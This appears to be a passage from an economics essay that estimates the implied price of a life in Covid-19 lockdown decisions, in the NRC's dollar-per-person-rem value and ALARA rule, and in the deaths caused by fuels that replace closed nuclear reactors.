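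In *Cross-Country Comparisons of Covid-19*, Balmford, Annan and colleagues (2020) assumed that lockdown policy caused 15 per cent of each country's loss of GDP, a figure they took from three early studies. The United Kingdom's 6 per cent loss came to about £130 billion. Lockdown policy cost about £20 billion if it caused 15 per cent of that loss, and about £80 billion if it caused 60 per cent.

### How many deaths the restrictions averted

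The projections governments saw in March 2020 implied that restrictions would have enormous benefits. Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London projected between 410,000 and 550,000 deaths in Great Britain without any measures, depending on how easily the virus spread. With the suppression policies the team modelled, the total fell to between 5,600 and 120,000. The projections without measures did not account for people changing their behaviour on their own, even as the epidemic peaked.

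Economists soon put monetary values on projections like these. Balmford and colleagues report that Greenstone and Nigam's *Does Social Distancing Matter?* (2020) valued the benefit of social distancing in the United States at about $8 trillion, more than a third of a year's GDP. Hall and colleagues, cited in *Impact of COVID-19 Containment Measures on Unemployment*, used a model to estimate that people would give up as much as 41 per cent of their consumption to avoid a death rate of 0.81 per cent.

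Some researchers later fitted their models to recorded deaths but still attributed the whole change in behaviour to the orders. Flaxman and colleagues (2020) concluded that lockdowns had saved about three million lives in Europe. Balmford and colleagues estimated that by 24 June 2020 lockdowns had saved 424,000 lives in the United Kingdom and 2.3 million in the United States. They warned against taking these totals too literally, since many people would have kept their distance without a formal lockdown.

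Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2024), in *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?*, reached a very different conclusion by pooling only studies that compared how deaths changed in places with stricter and looser rules. The places with looser rules show what people elsewhere might have done with less compulsion. Herby and colleagues excluded every forecast from an epidemic model, including the Imperial projections. They also excluded the study by Flaxman and colleagues because it assumed that voluntary distancing had no effect.

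*Did lockdowns work?*, a summary from the IEA, the London think tank that published the book, gives two estimates of how much the average lockdown in spring 2020 reduced Covid-19 deaths. Studies of specific measures suggest 10.7 per cent, or about 23,000 fewer deaths in Europe and 16,000 fewer in the United States. Studies that used an index of how strict the rules were suggest only 3.2 per cent, which a separate IEA announcement converts into 1,700 deaths avoided in England and Wales, 6,000 across Europe and 4,000 in the United States.

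The 3.2 per cent is the effect of a typical lockdown compared with milder policies such as Sweden's. Since Sweden had restrictions too, the figure is an estimate of the effect of extra strictness, and the effect of having any restrictions could be a good deal larger. Herby and colleagues also left out studies that looked only at timing, because they thought well-timed lockdowns would exaggerate the effect of the average one. That is reasonable for judging how the average lockdown performed, but less helpful to a government deciding whether to act this week or next.

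Their comparison could also be wrong if governments that expected a worse outbreak imposed stricter rules, because the worse outbreak would hide the rules' benefit. Herby and colleagues reply that governments mostly copied their neighbours, and that no European country with more than 100,000 people had recorded more than one Covid death per million when its rules became fairly strict. Other academics raised concerns about the subject and execution of an earlier version of the work in *Comment on "A literature review and meta-analysis of the effects of lockdowns"* (2022). Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2023) published a reply, but the dispute remains unresolved.

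The evidence on behaviour counts against the highest estimates. Customers had begun staying away from businesses before most US orders took effect, so a model that assumes people don't react to the danger on their own will overestimate how many lives the orders saved. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* describes other US studies suggesting that legally binding measures explained little of the change in behaviour.

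The orders may have saved many lives even if most of the change in behaviour was voluntary. Arnon, Ricco and Smetters (2020), whose work Fernández-Villaverde and Jones discuss, modelled the epidemic and the economy together using US county data. They concluded that voluntary changes accounted for most of the fall in contacts and employment, but that government measures still cut deaths by 30 per cent in the first three months. This is possible partly because people protect themselves without fully considering the risk they pose to others. An order mostly affects those who would otherwise have taken the least care, and their contacts may do disproportionate harm. In remarks published by Chicago Booth, Syverson also says that lockdowns could have had an effect even if fear drove most behaviour.

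### The week before the UK lockdown

The UK government advised people to isolate if ill and to keep their distance from others on 16 March 2020, and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), modelling shows that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July.

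The Inquiry rejected the criticism that governments were wrong to impose the lockdown. It also concluded that the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if restrictions had come earlier. If so, earlier action would have saved both lives and output, and the delay was a mistake, not a trade of lives for money from which we could infer a price.

Ferguson's team at Imperial also produced the modelling behind the 23,000 figure. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026, GB News) reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact. They have a point about the presentation, since the Inquiry's announcement gives a single figure with no range, but that does not show the figure is too high. Herby and colleagues doubt that the timing of lockdowns mattered much. They argue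 that every European country and US state that the virus hit early and hard in spring 2020 had high mortality, while places it reached later had low mortality regardless of when they locked down.

Balmford and colleagues had estimated that locking down three days earlier would have saved 20,000 lives in the United Kingdom, nearly as many as the Inquiry's figure for a whole week in England. One reason for their higher estimate may be that they assumed the virus spread at a constant rate until 23 March. If people began to cut their contacts after the advice of 16 March, the epidemic was already slowing, and a few days' delay led to fewer deaths than the model implies.

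### The price implied by the date of a lockdown

Balmford and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate what governments were willing to pay to save a life. They reasoned that if a government had locked down three days later, it would have preserved some output, but more people would have died. By not waiting, it accepted a price per life saved. Locking down three days earlier would have saved more lives at a higher price per life, which the government rejected by not acting sooner. The price it was willing to pay should lie between the two.

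They calculated the cost of three extra days as follows:

cost = (3 / length of lockdown in days) × forecast loss of GDP × 0.15

The forecast loss is the difference between the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for 2020 made before and after the pandemic began. For the United Kingdom, the paper's results imply a cost of about $2.15 billion. Dividing this by the 20,000 lives an earlier lockdown would have saved gives a rejected price of $108,000 per life, and dividing it by the 32,000 additional deaths a later lockdown would have caused gives an accepted price of $67,000.

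| Country | Lives saved by acting 3 days earlier | Lives lost by acting 3 days later | Price accepted | Price rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 4,600 | 7,700 | $55,000 | $93,000 |
| Italy | 18,100 | 29,100 | $59,000 | $95,000 |
| United Kingdom | 20,000 | 32,000 | $67,000 | $108,000 |
| United States | 51,100 | 90,000 | $87,000 | $152,000 |
| China (Hubei) | 2,200 | 4,000 | $108,000 | $202,000 |
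| Germany | 4,000 | 7,900 | $525,000 | $1.03 million |
| Denmark | 300 | 500 | $807,000 | $1.5 million |
| New Zealand | 37 | 72 | $3.5 million | $6.8 million |
| South Korea | 105 | 182 | $6.7 million | $11.6 million |

(The University of Exeter's *'Price of life' lowest in UK during COVID-19 pandemic, study finds*, a press release, gives the figures for South Korea and New Zealand the wrong way round.)

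South Korea's rejected price is more than 100 times the UK's, although three days of lockdown cost similar amounts, about $1.2 billion in South Korea and $2.15 billion in the UK. Almost all of the difference comes from the number of lives those days would save. Infections grow exponentially, so a three-day delay leads to far more deaths when a country already has many cases. A government that acts early therefore pays a lot for each life that the last three days save, even if the lockdown as a whole saves lives at a low price.

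That is the difference between marginal and average cost. South Korea may only have had better tests or recent experience of other epidemics, and acted while cases were low. Its high figure therefore doesn't show that its government valued a life 100 times as much as the British government did.

The figures for early movers are probably too high for another reason. Balmford and colleagues counted deaths only up to 24 June 2020, but a country that keeps infections low until vaccines arrive goes on avoiding deaths long after that. Australia, which is not among their nine countries, shows how much this can matter. *Thinking politically about intersectoral action* puts its excess deaths at 66 per 100,000 people by December 2022, compared with more than 250 in the United Kingdom and the United States.

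The figures for countries that acted late are probably too low, because Balmford and colleagues treated cost and deaths differently. They attributed only 15 per cent of the lost GDP to lockdowns, reasoning that most of the loss would have happened anyway. But they attributed the whole slowdown in infections to lockdowns, assuming that nobody would have been careful without them.

One way to compare the cost and the lives saved consistently is to include the effects of everyone's caution in both, which means counting the full loss of GDP as the cost. The UK range then rises to between about $450,000 and $720,000 per life, and Germany's to between $3.5 million and $6.9 million. These figures cover the whole response to the virus, private and public, so they aren't prices that any government chose.

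The estimate of lives saved may also be too high. *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery* reports a study of US counties by Amuedo-Dorantes and colleagues, which estimated that locking down one day earlier would have reduced the national death rate by 2.4 per cent. At that rate, locking down three days earlier would have reduced deaths by about 7 per cent, whereas the 51,100 lives in the Exeter model equal nearly half of the deaths that the United States had recorded by 9 June. With the smaller effect, the rejected US price would be close to $1 million per life instead of $152,000.

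Even that is far below the $14.1 million that HHS now uses for a statistical life. The UK Treasury uses about £2 million ($2.5 million), more than three times the corrected UK price of $720,000. If officials understood the choice, they declined to save lives at a price they should have paid under their own guidance.

Balmford and colleagues argue that they did understand it. Newspapers were reporting by 7 March that the lockdown in Wuhan seemed to be working, and there is evidence that scientific advisers told the UK government about the benefits of a lockdown two weeks before it imposed one. But the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that all four UK governments had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat. It also found that by the time they first considered a compulsory lockdown, it was already too late to avoid one; they "had no choice by then", according to the chair's statement in the Inquiry's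 *Module 2 Report*.

A government that underestimates an epidemic will lock down late no matter how highly it values lives. The low UK price is therefore better evidence of poor information and slow decisions than of what British people or ministers would pay for safety. The same is probably true of the other countries that acted late.

### Counting years instead of lives

People who died of Covid-19 were mostly old, and many were already ill. Dolan and Jenkins (2020) show how much this affects the value of preventing such deaths in *Estimating the monetary value of the deaths prevented*, a London School of Economics paper. They estimated what the UK government could have expected to gain in March 2020 by switching from slowing the epidemic to suppressing it.

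They started from Imperial's projection of 250,000 deaths under the milder policy and Ferguson's expectation of fewer than 20,000 under suppression, a difference of 230,000. They assumed that half of those people would have died within a year anyway, which left 115,000. They added 44,000 deaths from a shortage of intensive care beds, and 19,000 from other causes that a lockdown also reduces, such as air pollution, influenza and road accidents. The total was about 177,000.

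Preventing those deaths was worth £355 billion at £2 million each, or about 16 per cent of GDP. Dolan and Jenkins instead valued the life-years saved. They used the HHS method with 40 remaining years and a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, which gives about £67,000 per life-year. They assumed that most of those saved from Covid-19 had eight years left, so preventing one such death was worth about £500,000, a quarter of the standard value. On that basis, the total benefit was £100 billion, or about 5 per cent of GDP.

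NICE, the body that decides which treatments the National Health Service should pay for, normally accepts a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of life in good health. When Dolan and Jenkins used NICE's values for life-years, the estimated benefit fell further, to £51 billion, even though the number of deaths prevented was the same in every estimate.

If the switch to suppression cost £130 billion in lost output, its benefits far exceed its cost when each death counts equally, but fall short when they are measured in life-years. This attributes the whole loss to the policy, including the part caused by people choosing to be cautious. If government orders caused only 15 per cent of the loss, the policy cost about £20 billion, which is less than any of these estimates of its benefits.

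Dolan and Jenkins took the number of deaths from a projection that left out voluntary changes in behaviour, which also inflates their estimate of the benefits. A more useful question is how many deaths the orders had to avert to be worth their cost. For life-years, the table below uses £565,000 per death (the £100 billion divided by the 177,000 deaths).

| Share of the lost GDP due to orders | Cost of the orders | Deaths averted to break even, at £2 million each | Deaths averted to break even, counting life-years |
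|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | £20 billion | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| 60% | £80 billion | 40,000 | 142,000 |
| 100% | £130 billion | 65,000 | 230,000 |

The 424,000 lives in the Exeter model exceed every number in the table. The 1,700 lives that Herby and colleagues credit strict rules with saving in England and Wales are below every number in it, but their figure covers only the effect of the extra strictness, while the costs here are for all the restrictions.

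Arnon and colleagues' estimates of the economic and health effects are easier to compare, because both allow for voluntary behaviour. If UK orders also cut deaths by 30 per cent, they averted about 17,000 deaths that would otherwise have appeared in official figures by early June, or about 29,000 after allowing for the deaths that Balmford and colleagues think went unrecorded. At a cost of £20 billion, that is between £700,000 and £1.2 million per life.

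This rough figure applies an American estimate to British deaths, but it is probably closer to the truth than $100,000 or tens of millions. On these numbers, the orders were worth their cost if preventing a death is valued at £2 million, but not if the value is based on the years of life saved. The result would differ in the United States, where HHS's value of $611,000 per life-year makes eight more years worth about $4.3 million after discounting, well above the cost.

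### Lost schooling and liberty

School closures barely show up in GDP. Statisticians measure the output of public services largely by the cost of providing them, and governments kept paying teachers while classrooms were empty. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones point out that measured US government consumption rose by 0.6 per cent in the second quarter of 2020, while GDP fell by 9 per cent. The loss from missed lessons appears in GDP only later, if the pupils earn less as adults.

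A small loss of earnings per child can add up to a large sum. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a country has 10 million pupils, each can expect lifetime earnings worth £500,000 today, and school closures reduce those earnings by 1 per cent. The loss is £50 billion, about the same as the benefit of the UK's switch to suppression on NICE's values. Some parents would have kept their children at home even if schools had stayed open, but a cost-benefit study that omits schooling may be missing its largest cost.

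The people who bore this cost were also much younger than those who gained most from the restrictions. Dolan and Jenkins say a full analysis would have to consider this transfer from younger to older people. They list other harms they did not price, including loneliness, domestic violence, child abuse and being unable to see a doctor. Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) quotes the UK Inquiry as saying that lockdown left "lasting scars", especially for children.

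The loss of liberty is harder still to value because it has no market price, but dividing the benefit among the population gives a break-even figure. The £100 billion benefit comes to just under £1,600 per person, or about £33 a day over the 49 days from 23 March to 11 May 2020, when the strictest UK rules applied. If the average person would have needed more than £33 a day to accept the restrictions, the loss of liberty alone outweighed the life-years saved. Valuing each death at £2 million raises the break-even figure to about £114 a day.

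This calculation should count only the restrictions that people would not have chosen for themselves. Someone who was afraid to go out in April 2020 lost little from an order to stay in, but £33 a day may have been far too little to compensate someone who lived alone and would gladly have taken the risk.

The UK Inquiry found that governments had not looked closely enough at the wider social and economic effects of a lockdown, or at how closing schools would affect children's education and health. Ministers could hardly have judged those losses worth accepting if they had not examined them, so the price of a life implied by the lockdown reflects at most the costs they had in mind.

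## The price of safety written into nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and other users of radioactive material, publishes a dollar value for each unit of radiation dose that a safety measure prevents. Its staff use that value when they decide whether to make plants adopt the measure. The British government, by contrast, could order a lockdown without stating what it would pay to prevent a death.

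The person-rem is the unit of collective dose, which is the sum of the radiation doses to everyone exposed. A rem measures the dose to one person, adjusted for how much harm each type of radiation does. A whole-body CT scan gives about 1 rem, and the average American receives about 0.62 rem a year from natural sources and medical imaging. A collective dose of 1,000 person-rem could be 1,000 people receiving 1 rem each or 100,000 people receiving 0.01 rem each.

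### From $1,000 to $7,300

The NRC now calculates its price by multiplying two numbers:

price per person-rem = value of a statistical life × risk of death per person-rem

The first price was not based on such a calculation. The NRC's 2022 report, *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy*, describes how the Commission chose it. In 1975 the Commission was writing a rule on routine releases from reactors and wanted a cost-benefit test for waste-treatment equipment. The studies it had valued a person-rem at between $10 and $980. The Commissioners said there was no consensus on the right figure and adopted $1,000 "as an interim measure", slightly more than the highest estimate.

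The interim value lasted 20 years. In 1985 the staff extended it to cover property damage around a plant as well as harm to health. The 1995 revision limited it to health again and was the first to derive it from a value of a statistical life.

| Price | Value of a statistical life | Risk per person-rem | Price per person-rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 interim value | none | none | $1,000 |
| 1995 revision | $3 million | 7.3 in 10,000 | $2,000 |
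| 2022 revision, in 2014 dollars | $9.0 million | 5.8 in 10,000 | $5,200 |
| Current value, in 2025 dollars | $12.6 million | 5.8 in 10,000 | $7,300 |

The 1995 multiplication gives $2,190, which the NRC rounded to $2,000. Its risk figure came from an international body and included an allowance for non-fatal cancers and hereditary harm. The 2022 revision switched to an EPA estimate that counts only cancer deaths, and averaged the EPA's and the Department of Transportation's values of a statistical life. The value per life had tripled, but the risk figure was a fifth lower, so the price rose by a factor of 2.6.

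The NRC now adjusts the price each year for inflation and income growth. Its *Regulatory Analysis* web page, last updated in March 2026, gives the $7,300 figure, along with low and high values of $4,300 and $10,700 for testing how much the result depends on the price.

One regulation still requires companies designing waste-treatment systems for reactors to use the original $1,000 per person-rem, although consumer prices have risen nearly sixfold since 1975. The agency therefore values avoiding a person-rem at $1,000 if it would come from a plant's routine releases and at $7,300 if it would come from an accident.

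### Where the price applies

The NRC can require whatever it considers necessary for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and those measures face no cost test. An operator that cannot afford them cannot hold a licence for the plant. The implied cost per life of these measures could be far above or far below the published price of $12.6 million, and we cannot infer which from that price.

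The price matters for improvements that go beyond adequate protection. To impose a backfit, which is a change to a plant it has already licensed, the NRC normally has to show that the change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. Because both are required, even a cheap improvement can be rejected if it adds too little protection.

A hypothetical reactor illustrates the calculation. It has 30 years left to run and a 5 in 100,000 chance of a severe accident each year. Such an accident would expose the surrounding population to 5 million person-rem of radiation. A second cooling system would lower the annual chance to 3 in 100,000.

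expected dose averted = 0.00002 × 5,000,000 × 30 = 3,000 person-rem

At $7,300 per person-rem, that is worth $21.9 million. Much of the benefit lies years ahead, so the staff would discount it to $14.3 million at 3 per cent a year or $9.1 million at 7 per cent. If the system costs $12 million, it passes the test only at the lower rate.

By this estimate, the system has a 6 in 10,000 chance of preventing an accident that would cause about 2,900 cancer deaths, so it prevents 1.7 deaths on average.

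A full analysis would add other losses. If the accident would also do $20 billion of damage to land and buildings, avoiding that risk is worth another $7.8 million at a 3 per cent discount rate. This raises the most the system could cost to about $22 million. Dividing $22 million by the deaths prevented would overstate the price per life, since over a third of it is for protecting property.

The NRC also bars its staff from using the price for doses large enough to kill someone quickly or cause radiation sickness. The price covers small increases in many people's risk of cancer, and the NRC expects to handle the rare exceptions case by case.

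Whether a measure is necessary for adequate protection can matter more than its cost. The owner has to install the second cooling system, even at $200 million, if the Commission judges it necessary for adequate protection, but $12 million may be too much for a plant the Commission already judges safe enough. Unlike most official values of a statistical life, the $7,300 does limit what the regulator will impose, but only for plants it already considers adequately safe.

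### The charge that the price was too low

Unlike most critics of nuclear regulation, Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, argued that it demands too little. In *The NRC and the Value of Life*, Lyman (2011) pointed out that other federal agencies valued a life at $5 million to $9 million, while the NRC still used $3 million. Plants therefore did not have to add safety systems that would have been worth their cost at another agency's figure.

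The invented reactor shows how that could happen. In 2011, at $2,000 per person-rem and a 3 per cent discount rate, the health benefit of the cooling system would have been $3.9 million. At $5 million per life, the lowest value the other agencies used, and with the risk figure then in use, it would have been $7.2 million. The NRC would therefore have rejected a $6 million cooling system that was justified at any of the other agencies' values.

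Lyman was right that the NRC's figure was too low, and the 2022 revision brought it into line with other agencies' values. The practical effect is less certain. He named no safety system that had failed the cost-benefit test at $3 million and would have passed at $9 million. When plants applied to renew their licences, the staff also took a second look at any accident measure whose estimated cost was within two to five times its benefit. The other agencies' values were between 1.7 and 3 times the NRC's, so many of the measures wrongly excluded by the low figure should have received that second look, though it did not oblige anyone to install them.

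### Why every small dose counts

The price depends on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose. Without that assumption, adding up person-rem makes little sense. If 0.01 rem did no harm, exposing 100,000 people to that dose would cause no deaths, while exposing 1,000 people to 1 rem each might still cause some, even though both total 1,000 person-rem.

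Much of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs. Their risk of solid cancers is roughly proportional to dose down to about 10 rem. Below that, the effect is too small to detect among cancers from other causes. If 10,000 people each receive 1 rem, the model predicts 5.8 extra cancer deaths. But about 2,000 of the 10,000 would die of solid cancers anyway, and chance alone could easily change that number by 40 in either direction.

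Opponents of the model read the lack of a visible effect as evidence of safety. According to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025), researchers at Idaho National Laboratory found that studies had generally not shown statistically significant harm from doses below 10 rem received slowly. They argued that cells repair much of the damage from low doses. They proposed raising the public limit fivefold, to 0.5 rem a year, and keeping the limit for workers at 5 rem, with no duty to reduce doses further.

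The lack of statistically significant results is weak evidence by itself, because most studies would miss a risk of the predicted size even if it were real. The argument from cell repair is better, but it doesn't show where a safe threshold would be. The EPA's risk figure already assumes that low doses do less harm per rem than high ones. The Scientific American article *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) cites recent large studies of nuclear workers that suggest low doses do raise the risk of cancer.

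This uncertainty makes the price of a life uncertain too. The EPA's 90 per cent confidence interval for the risk runs from 2.8 to 10 deaths per 10,000 person-rem. Paying $7,300 to avert one person-rem therefore means paying between $7.3 million and $26 million per death averted. If there is a threshold below which radiation causes no deaths, the same payment to avert a very small dose prevents none.

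### The duty to keep going

US law limits radiation doses from licensed nuclear facilities to 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem a year for a member of the public. For about 50 years the NRC has also required licensees to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). They must make every reasonable effort to get doses as far below the limits as is practical, taking account of technology, cost and the benefits of nuclear energy.

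On paper, ALARA includes a stopping point, since a reduction that costs too much isn't reasonable. But the linear model implies that every further reduction does some good, and the rule does not say how much good is enough. Suppose a plant considers three successive ways to reduce its workers' exposure:

| Step | Cost | Dose averted | Cost per person-rem | Implied cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
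| Shielding | $100,000 | 50 person-rem | $2,000 | $3.4 million |
| Remote tools | $500,000 | 20 person-rem | $25,000 | $43 million |
| A robot | $1 million | 5 person-rem | $200,000 | $345 million |

At the official price, the plant should buy the shielding and nothing more. But a manager who worries that an inspector will ask why the plant didn't buy the remote tools may buy them anyway, and may face the same question about the robot the next year. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Pappas that companies ended up reducing doses as far as possible and "the 'reasonable' part got lost".

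The NRC has conceded part of this. When it rejected petitions to abandon the linear model in 2021, it said that ALARA required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. In its 2026 proposal, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the NRC still describes the rule that way but adds that licensees and regulators have often pursued dose reductions "without a reasonable stopping point". It also reports that companies' own benchmarks for spending on dose reduction vary widely and generally "significantly exceed" the official price.

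Some of that excess has causes other than ALARA. A welder who reaches the annual limit has to stop work, and a plant may have few other people with the same skills. Paying more than $7,300 to spare that welder one rem can make business sense even if the company ignores the risk of cancer. The 2022 report called these considerations valid and predicted that companies would go on using higher values. The 2026 proposal cites the high benchmarks as a sign that the rule is unclear.

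The published price is therefore a poor guide to what the industry spends per life saved. The older league tables can't replace it, because their entries for radiation controls contain errors. The NRC's evidence supports the claim that many companies spend well above the published price, but it doesn't show how much of the extra spending is due to regulation.

### The order to reconsider

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its rules so that the country could expand nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The order criticised the linear model as lacking a "sound scientific basis", as quoted by the American Institute of Physics. It directed the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead.

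The Energy Department, which oversees its own nuclear sites, had stopped using ALARA by July 2026, according to WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026). The NRC (2026) announced its own proposal on 1 July and published it in the Federal Register two weeks later. The proposal would remove ALARA from the regulations but keep the existing annual dose limits. It would also keep the linear model, because the Commission found no alternative with enough scientific support.

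The NRC proposes replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", with more precautions as doses rise. Employers would have to train workers who might receive more than 100 millirem a year and monitor those who might receive more than 500. Both requirements already exist, according to a legal analysis (Mondaq, 2026). Companies could skip analyzing doses to the public below 25 millirem a year. Between 25 and 100 millirem, they could use a cost-benefit test to decide whether to take more precautions.

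The official price would become much more important under this system because it would supply the stopping point that ALARA lacked. Mondaq expects the guidance to give $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable value. That figure is in 2014 dollars, so a company that used it without updating would undervalue safety by nearly 30 per cent. The old $2,000 figure became outdated in the same way.

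The limits would be more flexible than they appear in the announcement. Employers could plan for a worker to receive 10 rem in one year, twice the usual limit, as long as the total over five years stayed within 25 rem. A dose of 10 rem carries a 1 in 170 risk of fatal cancer under the linear model. Licensees could also apply for higher public limits case by case, and the proposal would remove the current ceiling of 500 millirem a year on these exceptions.

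Comments on the proposed radiation rule closed on 31 August 2026. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reported that the rule could take effect early in 2027. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a different rule, on licensing hearings, that the NRC published under the same order on 3 November. No final radiation rule had appeared by late November.

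### Whether doses would rise

NRC Chairman Ho Nieh compares ALARA to a road where the speed limit is 55 miles an hour but drivers must also go as slowly as reasonably achievable, and nobody can say whether that means 50 or 25. He expects little change at existing reactors. He thinks the change will mainly help companies designing small new reactors, which need to know in advance how much shielding is enough. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) confirms that current licensees could keep their programmes unchanged.

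The industry says it would keep doses low without the rule. High-radiation areas are slow and expensive to work in, because a plant has to restrict access and do more surveys. Lyman replies that without ALARA, companies would have less reason to maintain the practices that protect workers and the public. Amir Bahadori, a nuclear engineer at Kansas State University, told Pappas he was not convinced that public doses would stay as low without regulatory pressure.

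The industry's argument is fairly convincing for workers, since companies already pay so much to reduce their exposure by a rem. It is weaker for people who live nearby, because lowering their dose doesn't save the plant any labour. Without the rule, the company would have less reason to pay for it. Under ALARA, plants aim to keep exposure from their waste water to 3 millirem a year. Pappas reports that the proposal would drop this objective and require action only at 25 millirem.

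David Garmon, an NRC staff member, told a public meeting that companies would have to report releases above the 25 millirem threshold but would still "record and monitor" smaller ones, down to zero, according to ASNT (2026), a society for people who inspect industrial equipment. Monitoring would reveal an increase but would not oblige the company to reverse it.

By the NRC's own figures, a small increase in radiation doses would cancel the proposal's gains. The agency expects the proposal to save the industry $9.53 million a year, and itself and state regulators another $0.95 million. At the NRC's price of $7,300 per person-rem, an increase of about 1,400 person-rem a year across the country would cancel those savings. That is 14 millirem for each of 100,000 workers, or 1.4 millirem for each of a million neighbours. Both doses are tiny compared with the legal limits, and the neighbours' dose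 is also far below the level that would require analysis. If the true risk of small doses is half what the linear model predicts, the increase would have to be twice as large to cancel the savings.

Such an increase is possible but not inevitable. Plants already own their filters and shielding, and people living within a few miles of a reactor receive only about 0.1 millirem a year from it. Judging whether the rule passes the NRC's own test requires an estimate of any change in dose, and the proposal's summary of costs and benefits doesn't give one.

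The projected savings are also hard to reconcile with the complaint that ALARA imposes great economic costs. The whole industry would save less than $10 million a year, while a single new plant can cost more than $30 billion. The estimate may miss savings from simpler designs for reactors not yet built, and the NRC says it could not quantify every benefit. Companies might also keep spending nearly as much on dose reduction for their own reasons. Either way, the official figures give little support to the idea that removing ALARA alone would make nuclear power much cheaper.

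## Nuclear power forgone and the deaths caused by its replacements

A safety rule can prevent accidents at every reactor in operation and still cost lives, if it makes reactors so expensive that power companies build coal plants instead. Economists call this a risk-for-risk trade-off. Slowing down a technology leaves in place, or brings back, the harms that the technology would have displaced. Those deaths have to go into the calculation too:

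implied cost per life = cost of the measure / (deaths it averts − deaths it causes)

A reactor safety rule can cause more deaths than it prevents even if it leads to only a few cancelled reactors. Suppose a rule halves a reactor's chance of a severe accident, from 1 in 20,000 a year to 1 in 40,000, and that such an accident would eventually kill 20,000 people. On average, the rule prevents half a death per reactor each year. According to a 2010 US National Research Council study cited in Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, the extra air pollution would have caused thousands of premature deaths a year if coal plants had replaced all 104 American reactors in 2005. If "thousands" means 5,000, that is about 48 deaths a year for each reactor. The rule therefore causes more deaths than it prevents if it leads companies to build coal plants in place of more than about one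 planned reactor in a hundred. With gas plants, which pollute much less, it would take more cancellations.

Beyond that point the denominator is negative, and the result is no longer a price per life saved. A measure that costs $1 billion and causes 100 more deaths than it averts comes out at −$10 million per life, the same as one that saves $1 billion and 100 lives.

### How much of the cost comes from safety rules

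This argument matters only if safety rules make reactors much more expensive. American reactors are certainly expensive. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports that the estimate for two new reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, while recent Chinese plants took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion per reactor. NRC approval alone takes six or seven years. Regulators often add requirements after construction has begun, which causes large overruns. Since the 1980s, companies have abandoned 90 unfinished reactors worldwide, 40 of them in the United States.

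The routine costs of regulation are small compared with the $9 billion overrun in Georgia. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate by the American Action Forum, a think tank, that the average US plant bears about $60 million a year in compliance costs, NRC fees and liabilities. The overrun equals 150 years of those costs. If regulation is the main reason reactors cost so much, it must raise costs mostly through design changes and delays.

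*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compares costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. Costs rose steeply in the United States, rose more gently in most of the other countries and fell in South Korea. The paper concludes that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive over time.

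The sample covers 58 per cent of the reactors ever built, but it leaves out Britain, China and the Soviet Union. Critics also object that nobody has independently audited the South Korean figures, which matter a great deal to the conclusion. The costs exclude interest during construction, so they miss some of the effect of regulation, because delay is one of the main ways a regulator can make a plant more expensive. Even perfect data would not isolate the effect of safety rules, because South Korea, unlike the United States, built similar reactors one after another with the same firms.

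*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the costs of American plants item by item. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. On recent projects, labour productivity was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

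These categories don't cleanly separate regulation from bad management, because a rule that requires more inspections also requires more supervisors. Still, the evidence suggests that safety rules explain a substantial part, but far from all, of the rise in cost. Dividing the whole increase by the accident deaths averted will therefore overstate what Americans paid for nuclear safety.

Closing a working reactor is a cleaner test because the owner has already paid for construction, the government's purpose is usually clear, and other power plants must replace the lost electricity immediately.

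### Germany's closures after Fukushima

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, Germany decided in 2011 to phase out its reactors. In *Out of phase* (2022), Deschenes explains how he, Stephen Jarvis and Akshaya Jha estimated the effect of closing about 12 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, roughly half the country's total.

The three economists used data from 2010 to 2019 to train a machine-learning model that predicts each German power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, wind and solar output, and the limits of the transmission network. They then compared a scenario with the reactor closures to one in which the reactors kept running. With the closures, coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output, and wholesale electricity prices rose.

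*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022) estimates that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly in the value of lives lost to air pollution from fossil fuels. At €7 million per death, close to the OECD's average for rich countries, that range is consistent with about 210 deaths a year (if deaths make up half of the lowest total) to about 1,140 (if they make up all of the highest).

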